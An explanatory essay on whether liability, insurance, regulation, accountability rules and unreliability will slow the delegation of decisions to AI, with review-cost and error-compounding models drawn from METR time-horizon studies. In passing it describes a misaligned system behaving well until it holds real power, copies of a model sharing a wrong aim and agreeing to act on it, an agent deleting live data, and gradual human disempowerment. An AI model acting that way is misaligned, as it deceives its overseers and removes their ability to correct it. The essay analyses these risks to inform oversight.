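# Liability, accountability and reliability as limits on delegating decisions to AI

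## The claim that legal and practical requirements will slow delegation to AI

Delegation to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting an AI system make or carry out a decision without a person approving it first. A bank delegates when its software rejects a loan application and the letter goes out before any employee has looked at the file. If a loan officer reads the software's recommendation and then decides, the bank has kept human review, in which a person checks the output before it takes effect. Firms and public agencies have automated some decisions for decades, but software can now plausibly make a wider range of decisions, so organisations can save more money by removing the person.

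People who study the risks of AI disagree about how far delegation to AI will go. Some expect competition to push firms and governments into handing over one decision after another until nobody can reverse the process. Others argue that lawsuits, insurers, regulators, the need for someone to be accountable and the unreliability of the systems will slow delegation enough for humans to stay in control.

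### The worry

Competition can push firms to delegate decisions to AI. If an insurer lets AI approve payouts instead of staff, it spends less on each claim, settles in minutes instead of days and can cut its premiums. Its rivals must then do the same or lose customers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to the whole economy in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. A company that insisted on strict human oversight would then fall behind those that ceded control, and might be unable to compete at all. The pressure is greater because a human expert takes years to train, while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it day and night.

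Kulveit and colleagues argue that the eventual loss of human influence to AI could be effectively irreversible. A firm that regretted delegating work to AI could in principle rehire its staff, but a whole society might not be able to reverse course. Once people expect machines to take over a task, they stop learning it and employers stop paying for the training, so the skills needed to take the work back gradually disappear. Companies that profit from AI can also spend those profits on influencing law and public opinion, which makes it harder for a government to step in.

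The prospect is worse if an AI system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer or users did not intend. While a competent person reviews its decisions, a misaligned system can do only what that person approves. Once it makes the decisions itself, it can act on the wrong aims directly, and in thousands of places if thousands of firms run the same model. However, the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* does not depend on any system seeking power, because a long series of handovers, each sensible for the firm that makes it, could be enough to disempower people.

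The end state is disempowerment, in which humans lose the ability to steer or correct important outcomes, either suddenly or gradually. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilisational disaster, calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. This condition is useful because people often delegate without losing control. Shareholders, for example, let managers run a company but keep the power to dismiss them. Much delegation is therefore compatible with safety, provided that somebody can still undo it.

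Many people share this worry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected judgments from 272 experts, lists the delegation of key decisions to AI as a risk. One anonymous participant, citing gradual disempowerment among other things, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% under business as usual and 5% with pragmatic safeguards. This is one person's guess, and there is no record of similar past events to check it against.

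### The reply in four steps

Sceptics of this story rarely deny that the competitive pressure exists. They hold that it runs into costs. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Delegating a decision to an AI system carries costs, and these fall on whoever delegates.
2. The costs are large where decisions matter most.
3. They fall only slowly.
4. Therefore humans keep control for long enough to notice mistakes and correct them.

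The first step depends on who pays for harm, as well as on whether harm occurs. If a hospital never pays for injuries caused by its software, those injuries give it no financial reason to keep a doctor in charge. The second step concerns which decisions are kept from AI, since restricting spam filters would protect nobody from disempowerment. The third step is a forecast, and progress in AI affects it more directly than the other two. The conclusion needs further assumptions, chiefly that people will use the time gained by slowing delegation, and critics dispute the conclusion separately from the three steps.

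Five restraints can make delegating decisions to AI expensive or unlawful. The most basic is unreliability. AI systems make mistakes, which accumulate over long tasks, and someone has to find and fix them. Under liability law, a court can order a firm to compensate people its system has harmed. Insurers can charge for covering this risk, attach conditions or refuse to cover it. In some fields, such as medicine, a regulator must approve a system before anyone may use it for a given purpose. Many laws and professional codes also require a responsible person, such as a physician or an engineer, to answer for a decision, and software cannot fill that role.

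### AI as normal technology

The fullest statement of the sceptical view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University. They class AI with electricity and the internet and expect it to transform work. By "normal" they mean that it will spread gradually, as those technologies do, because even after models improve, companies need time to build products, people to change their habits, firms to reorganise and legislators to amend laws. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep improving fast. Neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing release should therefore change anyone's opinion of the thesis, and evidence for or against it has to come from what organisations do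 with AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning that make high-stakes decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them, such as who will commit another crime or which child is at risk of maltreatment. Most of these use decades-old statistical methods, usually a regression on a small set of hand-picked variables, and none use transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the lag to safety, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is for testers to foresee how it will behave in use. They give the example of a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether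 a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly relying on what a doctor had already found.

The list is good evidence that new methods enter such fields slowly, but weaker evidence of reluctance to delegate. Narayanan and Kapoor note that these applications have proliferated, and an old regression can affect a person's life as much as a new neural network can. Hospitals were also using the sepsis tool before its faults were known. The lag may also have causes other than safety, such as an agency keeping an old model because a new one would predict little better. The essay calls for more research into the reasons.

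Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that regulation will slow delegation. They describe "extremely strong safety-related speed limits" on highly consequential tasks, and cite the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act, which puts strict requirements on high-risk systems. They add that most high-risk sectors are heavily regulated whether or not a firm uses AI. Kulveit and colleagues see nearly the opposite, a regulatory vacuum in which AI is not subject to the minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes that make human workers expensive. Both descriptions can be true, because employing a machine brings few of the legal costs of employing a person, while a wrong medical decision breaks the same rules whoever made it.

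Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest case of people adopting AI without delegating to it also comes from medicine. The 2025 guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors reported using AI, including for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11% in 2023 and about 12% in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor credit malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation with keeping doctors from handing over their decisions. The numbers are old by the standards of the field, and asking for a second opinion is not delegation. Still, heavy use for paperwork and light use for judgment is what one would expect if the second premise were true.

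They compare the timing to the electrification of factories. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, productivity gains had still not shown up in the statistics. The gains came only after owners had redesigned whole factories around the production line. Presenting the essay at a World Bank conference, Narayanan said AI's transformative effects would unfold "over decades". He was a little more definite in his 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he said the remaining barriers, including regulation and reliability, may take a couple of decades to come down.

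#### Reliability and business sense

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main idea is a gap between capability and reliability. A system may be able to do a task, but not dependably enough to be left unsupervised. Self-driving cars show how long this gap can last. A program can master a board game in hours by playing against itself. Driving software improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades, because each round of practice put people at risk and developers could expand it only gradually. The gap has since appeared in AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little or no human input. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

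Narayanan derives a rule of thumb from this: for now, an agent can have any two of three properties, but not all three. The properties are being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running automatically. An aircraft's autopilot is automatic and high-stakes, but it does only one job. A chatbot that advises a surgeon is general-purpose and high-stakes, but it isn't automatic, because the surgeon still decides. He reports that many companies that rushed to automate whole business processes have since run into the limits and costs of doing so, including legal liability when an agent deletes live data.

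The 2025 essay's most important prediction for delegation is that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason people stay in control, with regulation in support. They grant that firms will always be tempted to let AI run larger tasks from end to end, but think the added risk of accidents will restrain them. They also expect organisations to try a system on minor matters before trusting it with major ones, so a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail early. A system that behaved well only until it held real power would pass these early trials, and they treat that possibility as an engineering problem for developers to detect and fix.

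Narayanan and Kapoor do not predict that people will go on approving each decision. They argue that requiring approval for every action loses most of the benefit of automation, so the reviewer either approves actions without scrutiny or loses out to a less safe competitor. They expect people to exercise control in other ways, such as periodic audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, automatic cut-outs, tight limits on what a system can access, and actions that people can reverse. A growing share of human jobs would consist of such work. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they therefore expect a good deal of delegation in the strict sense of the word. Kulveit and colleagues, however, doubt that this looser control will hold, because they expect AI labour to be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee.

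#### Where the authors limit their claim

The essay excludes military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This is a large exclusion, since *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how an arms race could push commanders to replace human operators with faster and possibly cheaper machines, until refusing to do so looks irresponsible. The argument from slow adoption also doesn't cover misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before doing harm with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter acknowledges this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), and they rely instead on society's defences against misuse.

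They also concede that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves without human help. They separate two arguments that the four-step version combines. Their economic argument is that better models will not eliminate the barriers to adoption. Their safety argument is mainly that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment. According to the guide, a reader can coherently accept one argument and reject the other. The first three steps belong mostly to the economic argument, while the conclusion is about safety.

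In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still hold that human and organisational change sets the pace more than capability does, and that slowing down can gain valuable time. But they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

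### When human review pays

A short calculation makes the argument easier to test. The formula and the dollar figures are illustrative and come from no published source. Take a deployer, meaning a firm or agency that uses an AI system in its own work. Reviewing one decision costs it *r*. An error does damage *D*, and the deployer bears a share *φ* of that damage, somewhere between none of it (0) and all of it (1). Errors occur at rate *p* without review and at the lower rate *p′* with it. Dropping human review pays when

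*r* > *φ* · *D* · (*p* − *p′*)

The right-hand side is the amount the deployer can expect a review to save it in payments for damage. Suppose a review costs $20 and the reviewer catches half of all errors.

| Situation | *D* | *φ* | *p* | Worth of a review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | $1,000 | 1 | 1% | $5 | dropped |
| High stakes | $10,000 | 1 | 1% | $50 | kept |
| High stakes, deployer bears a fifth of the damage | $10,000 | 0.2 | 1% | $10 | dropped |
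| High stakes, a tenth as many errors | $10,000 | 1 | 0.1% | $5 | dropped |

If the error rate is 1% and the deployer bears all the damage, the break-even point is $4,000. The deployer keeps review above that point and drops it below, consistent with the second premise. The first premise fails in the third row, where the deployer saves $20 by dropping a review that would have prevented $50 of expected damage, and other people bear most of the loss.

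The last row concerns the third premise. When errors become ten times rarer, the break-even point rises from $4,000 to $40,000, and deployers stop reviewing serious decisions that fall between those values. This can still be an improvement for ordinary mistakes, because the improved system without review causes $10 of expected damage per decision, compared with $50 for the old system with review. But a deployer estimates *p* from the mistakes it has seen, and a misaligned system might make very few of those. Nor does any deployer include the harm of humanity losing control in its calculation.

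The quality of review matters as much as its price. If a bored reviewer catches one error in ten instead of one in two, a high-stakes review is worth only $10, less than the $20 it costs, and the firm drops it. At lower stakes, selective review can still be worthwhile. If 1,000 low-stakes decisions contain ten errors, reviewing them all costs $20,000 and prevents $5,000 of damage. If the system can flag 100 doubtful cases that contain eight of the ten errors, reviewing only those costs $2,000 and prevents $4,000. This is the sort of arrangement Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind when they write about systems that learn when to refer a decision to a person, and it depends on the system identifying its doubtful cases.

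The restraints act on different parts of the inequality. Unreliability is measured by *p*, and by the gap between *p* and *p′* to the extent that people can spot the machine's errors. Liability raises *φ*, the deployer's share of the damage, towards 1 when a court makes the deployer pay for more of it. Insurance can move *φ* either way. A policy that covers AI errors lowers the deployer's share, though a premium tied to the error rate restores some of it. An exclusion, a clause that removes such losses from the policy, restores all of it.

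Regulatory approval requirements mostly operate outside this calculation. Where the law forbids unreviewed decisions until a regulator has cleared the system, the deployer cannot lawfully save *r* by dropping the review, and a fine for trying adds to the right-hand side. The need for a responsible person reduces *r* itself. If a physician must examine the case and sign anyway, dropping the review saves almost nothing, and the left-hand side shrinks towards zero. If she could also lose her licence over the outcome, part of the damage falls on the person who decides how carefully to examine the case.

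## How errors add up over long tasks

The error rate in the review calculation describes a single decision. An AI agent that moves a database or prepares a company's accounts makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and one bad one can spoil the result. Suppose a task has *n* steps, every step has to be right, and the agent gets each one right with probability *q*, whatever happened at the others. The whole task then succeeds with probability

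*qⁿ*

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without a mistake. To raise that chance to 99%, it would have to be right about 99.99% of the time at each step, which is one mistake in 10,000 steps instead of one in 100.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
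| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The rows show why sceptics expect long tasks to be hard to delegate. This may change as error rates fall, because each tenfold cut lets the agent take on a task ten times as long with the same chance of success, as the columns show. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2026) draws attention to this effect. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it raises the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time from about 69 steps to about 690.

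### Measuring tasks in human time

Real work rarely divides into countable steps, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and, for most tasks, averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve in which the success rate falls as the human time rises. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. Agents are usually several times faster than people on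 tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours, because an experienced employee who knew the project would need less time.

A 50% horizon is of little use to a firm that wants to drop human review. METR reports nothing above 80%, because a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a way to extrapolate. He noticed that METR's results roughly fit an agent with the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next stretch, given no failure so far, the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate produces the same curve as radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon *T*₅₀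 as the half-life. The chance of success at a task of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t* / *T*₅₀)

This is *qⁿ* with minutes in place of steps, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Solving for the length at which an agent succeeds with probability *s* gives

*Tₛ* = *T*₅₀ · ln(*s*) / ln(0.5)

For 99% the ratio of logarithms is about 1/69, so the 99% horizon reaches a given length log₂(69) ≈ 6.1 doublings after the 50% horizon does. METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at about seven months, while its latest update, from November 2026, gives 3.6 months. The table applies both doubling times to an agent whose 50% horizon is a 40-hour working week.

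| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon of the 40-hour agent | Doublings behind | Lag at 7 months per doubling | Lag at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 13 hours | 1.6 | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 6 hours | 2.7 | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 1/70 | 35 minutes | 6.1 | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 1/700 | 3.5 minutes | 9.4 | 66 months | 34 months |

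The third column supports the sceptics, since an agent that finishes half of its week-long tasks is 99% reliable only on tasks of about half an hour. The last column supports them much less. If the recent pace continued, agents would reach 99% reliability on week-long tasks in under two years, while Narayanan allows a couple of decades to overcome reliability and the other barriers.

These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, one failed part makes the whole task fail, so an agent never recovers from a mistake. The model also assumes the same risk of failure per minute throughout a task and across tasks. The lags further depend on the hazard rate continuing to halve at a steady pace and on METR's tasks resembling the work a firm wants done.

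Ord had some evidence for the model. His curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. The 50% and 80% horizons had also been doubling at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days, as a steadily falling hazard would imply. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The second is about a quarter of the first, and the formula predicts a third, but the difference was within the noise. The model fitted the human testers less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under a constant hazard implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at that length was more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing their earlier mistakes, or that the average mixes strong and weak testers.

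### Whether the risk changes during a task

In early 2026, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. The curve has an extra number, *k*, which is 1 if the hazard is constant, below 1 if it falls during the task and above 1 if it rises. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

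A falling hazard raises the chance of success on tasks longer than the 50% horizon. On shorter ones it does the reverse, because more of the failures come early. The formula becomes

*Tₛ* = *T*₅₀ · (ln(*s*) / ln(0.5))^(1/*k*)

and with *k* at 0.6 the 99% horizon shrinks from 1/69 of the 50% horizon to about 1/1,160. The agent with the 40-hour horizon would then be 99% dependable only on two-minute jobs. Ord warns against trusting such numbers, however. METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. A factor of 20 is more than four doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the recent pace and 30 at the older one.

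Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects to using a horizon curve to infer how an agent's hazard changes during a task, because the curve compares different tasks of different lengths and never follows one task as it gets longer. For example, an agent might have a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half, with a constant hazard within every task. It would complete 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks, whereas a single constant hazard that gave 72% at one hour would give less than 4% at ten. The combined curve flattens as though the agent became steadier with time, but this happens because nearly all the long tasks it completes come from the half with the longer half-life. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that neither a Weibull curve nor METR's type of curve, however well measured, can rule out a hazard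 that rises within each task.

Running the same task several times provides better evidence. If the hazard is constant, completing a one-hour task in two independent runs is exactly as hard as completing a two-hour task once. If the hazard rises, the second hour of the long task is riskier than the first, so completing the short task twice is easier. Zhao reports a calculation by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that the horizon at which four runs out of four succeed is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter, and a falling hazard would shorten it even more.

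Zhao's analysis of METR's published runs found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. Runs launched at separate times pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data and for three of the five strongest in the newer data. But when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with human testers, none of these ten models showed clear evidence of a rising hazard. The analysis also assumes that separate runs of a task succeed or fail independently, which the data cannot confirm. A shared fault in the test equipment that made runs fail together would look like a rising hazard.

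A rising hazard may mean that mistakes pile up as the agent works, or that tasks that take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for a machine. Human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly increases between two and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. An agent can therefore progress from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones.

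Sinha and colleagues directly observed errors within a single task. They gave models a complete plan and a table of words and numbers, so each turn required only looking up some numbers and adding them to a running total. Models that were almost perfect on the first turn became less accurate over later turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes of their own, and using a larger model did not fix this. Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided the problem. The task is artificial, but it shows that early errors can lead to later ones and that changing how models work can prevent this.

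High-reliability forecasts depend heavily on which estimate of *k* is right. For the 40-hour agent, the 99% horizon is two minutes if *k* is 0.6, 35 minutes if it is 1, and almost five hours if it is 2. Zhao's median estimate of *k* for the strongest models in the newer data is close to 2. The five-hour figure holds only if the deployer already knows how difficult each task is for the agent. A firm that doesn't know which tasks suit the agent still faces the pessimistic overall curve, whatever the value of *k* within each task.

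The dispute also affects how a firm should supervise an agent. If the hazard falls as a task goes on, the firm should check the early work most closely. If the hazard rises, splitting long tasks into short pieces works better. And if the curve mostly reflects differences between tasks, the firm gains most by learning which tasks to hand over. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that these differences are large. On tasks close to its horizon of a little over two hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

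### Recent measurements

In results published on 20 November 2026, METR evaluated publicly available models on a set of tasks that now includes much longer and more open-ended work (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In early 2025, the longest tasks that any model could complete with a 50% success rate took a person 59 minutes.

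The rate of growth is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Long horizons were especially uncertain on the old set of tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

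The models also showed weak judgment on the new tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The work-week figure therefore applies to tasks with a clear test of success, and a firm cannot assume that it also applies to deciding which projects to fund.

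#### Agents inside OpenAI

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises OpenAI's 18 November report on the work its own researchers delegate to agents. Of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate.

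Success also varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). OpenAI had found in an earlier report, *Research acceleration* (2026), that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months. An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome.

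These results don't fit a single constant hazard. With a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so 46% at two to four hours would imply about 21% at four to eight, but the agents achieved 35%. A Weibull curve through the two October figures has a *k* of about 0.43 and gives 80% success at roughly ten minutes. As Zhao's argument implies, a mixture of tasks the agents can do and tasks they cannot would produce the same pattern.

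OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite the agents' low reliability. In October, they ran an average of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day. They can tolerate a high error rate because each error does little damage. A failed experiment or faulty piece of code wastes some computing power and time, and they can usually discard it. The same success rate would be too low for an agent that paid suppliers or changed patients' prescriptions without review.

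#### Benchmarks against work in companies

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do at work. He compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons that METR's trend implies for the same models. At 80% success, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He also compared the in-house horizons with the benchmark horizon of the best model of 1 September, which was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies in-house horizons of about 12 and nine minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

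He responds to three objections in an addendum. One is that he estimated METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks and may not be the ideal measure for this purpose. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in his comparison. This could narrow the gap for Anthropic's models but would not explain why it is so wide for the other two companies.

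The third objection, that some of the tasks are impossible, seems the most serious. If nobody could have completed 15% of the tasks that researchers delegate, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Even a few impossible tasks can therefore make an 80% horizon look very short. Failing at an impossible task does little harm if the agent reports that it can't be done, but a plausible wrong answer is the kind of error a firm fears when it delegates.

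Naam also gives a more ordinary explanation for the gap, which is that benchmarks favour work a program can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. METR acknowledges that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judges the whole result instead of applying an automatic test. The in-house figures are the better guide for a firm deciding whether to drop human review. They show that agents need supervision on most jobs longer than a few minutes, but also that success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

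#### Consistency

An average success rate also does not show how predictable an agent is. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time. The first always solves the same half of its tasks, while the second solves any given task in about half of its attempts. A firm can give the first agent the tasks it handles and keep the rest, but it cannot safely let the second work unsupervised on any task.

Rabanser and colleagues built this distinction into their work on agent reliability. They measured consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes in the task or its surroundings, predictability of failure, and how much harm failures cause. They applied 12 such metrics to 14 models on two benchmarks and found that consistency had improved much less than accuracy. An agent could therefore rise in a ranking of average scores and still give different answers to the same request on different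 days. This is an obstacle to delegation because one successful trial of such an agent is weak evidence that its next attempt will succeed.

### Checks, retries and votes

The *qⁿ* calculation assumes that nobody catches a mistake before the task ends. Engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts by catching errors along the way, and they can do the same with AI agents.

The simplest method is to check each step automatically and retry it if it fails. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps and a check catches 95% of the errors without rejecting any correct work. If each retry is independent, about one error in 2,000 steps goes undetected, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 95%. Software is well suited to this method because programmers already write automated tests. The gain depends more on the quality of the check than on the skill of the agent. If the check caught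 only half the errors, success over 100 steps would be about 60%.

Retries do not help with a task the agent can never do. In METR's results for GPT-5, about a third of the tasks near its horizon were of this kind, so even a perfect check and unlimited attempts would raise success on tasks near the horizon only to about two thirds. A check is still useful for tasks the agent cannot do, because the firm then knows to give them to somebody else.

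Making actions reversible limits the damage from the errors that remain. An agent can work on a copy of a database, write a draft instead of sending an email, or save its progress so it can return to the last good state. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The engineer had to approve one decision instead of dozens, at the last point where rejecting the work would do no harm. These measures don't help once an agent has published a secret or sent money to a fraudster.

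#### Voting and its limits

Where no check exists, several copies of an agent can answer the same question and the majority can decide. With three copies, each right with probability *q*, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability *q*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*q*²(1 − *q*). Together these make

3*q*² − 2*q*³

If three copies of an AI system do each step independently and each is right 99% of the time, the majority answer is right about 99.97% of the time. Over 100 steps, using the majority answer raises the chance of getting every step right from 37% to 97%, but takes three times as much computing. Majority voting improves accuracy only if each copy is right more often than not. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

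Voting also helps only when the copies make different mistakes. Suppose half of the 1% error rate comes from a fault they share, such as a misleading sentence in the instructions or a false belief from training. All three copies then give the same wrong answer in those cases, so the majority still errs about 0.51% of the time, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is only 60%. If every error comes from a shared fault, voting has no effect. Misalignment would be a shared fault, since three copies of a model with the same wrong aim could agree to act on it.

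An agent's repeated runs at a task often succeed or fail together. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, every run had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Some of this agreement is harmless, because it includes tasks the agent always gets right. But the agreement means a firm cannot work out the benefit of voting from the average error rate alone. Using models from different developers may help if they did not learn the same mistakes from similar training data.

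#### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed how far error correction can go. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. At 99.8% accuracy per move, an unaided model would have practically no chance of finishing.

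The researchers asked a small, cheap model for one move at a time. Each request contained the current position and the strategy but no long history, so the model could not be misled by a record of past mistakes, as the models in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues had been. For every move, the researchers collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. They also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were signs of confused reasoning. The system made all the moves correctly.

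The result follows from the odds in such a race. Suppose answers are independent and right with probability *q*, and all wrong answers agree, which is the worst case. The odds that the right answer is the first to lead by three votes are then (*q* / (1 − *q*))³ to 1. At 99.8% accuracy this is about 124 million to one, so the chance of even one mistake in a million moves is below 1%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task would need only a few more votes per step.

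The experiment refutes the claim that small errors must eventually ruin any long task. It is weaker evidence about ordinary work, because the puzzle suits the method unusually well. The researchers supplied a correct strategy, every move had one right answer, and the current position contained all the information the model needed. Many jobs can't be divided into steps like these. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra remarks that even a typical one-hour task is nearly impossible to subdivide, though she wonders whether time horizons are still meaningful for projects that take several weeks.

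When a program can recognise a right answer, firms can use it to catch an agent's mistakes and developers can use it to train better agents. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success, has brought large gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the results. Unreliability is therefore likely to fade first as a limit on delegating this kind of work. No program can check a hiring decision or a company's choice of strategy in this way, and the results may take years to appear. To catch an agent's mistakes in such decisions in time, a firm still has to pay a person to look for them.

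## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

Once a firm stops paying people to check an agent's work, some of the agent's mistakes reach customers and strangers. The share of the damage that the firm bears (*φ* in the review calculation) depends mainly on tort liability, the duty under civil law to compensate someone for harm wrongfully caused. That share can be small because many victims never sue, others cannot prove their case, and some defendants could not pay if they lost.

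### A claim from start to finish

Suppose a property company lets an AI agent handle repair requests. A tenant writes that her boiler sounds odd and that she has had a headache all week. The agent books a routine visit for the following month, and no employee reads the message. The boiler is leaking carbon monoxide, and three days later the tenant is in hospital.

To win compensation, the tenant needs an injury that the law recognises, and poisoning clearly qualifies. She must show that the company owed her a duty of care, which is easy for a tenant. She must then prove that the company breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable person or professional. Her lawyers might argue that no reasonable firm lets software sort complaints that mention illness without a person looking at them.

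The plaintiff must next prove causation, meaning that proper care would have prevented her injury. If an employee would have read the message and booked the same routine visit, the claim fails because the missing review made no difference. If she proves causation, the court calculates her damages, including hospital bills, lost wages and pain.

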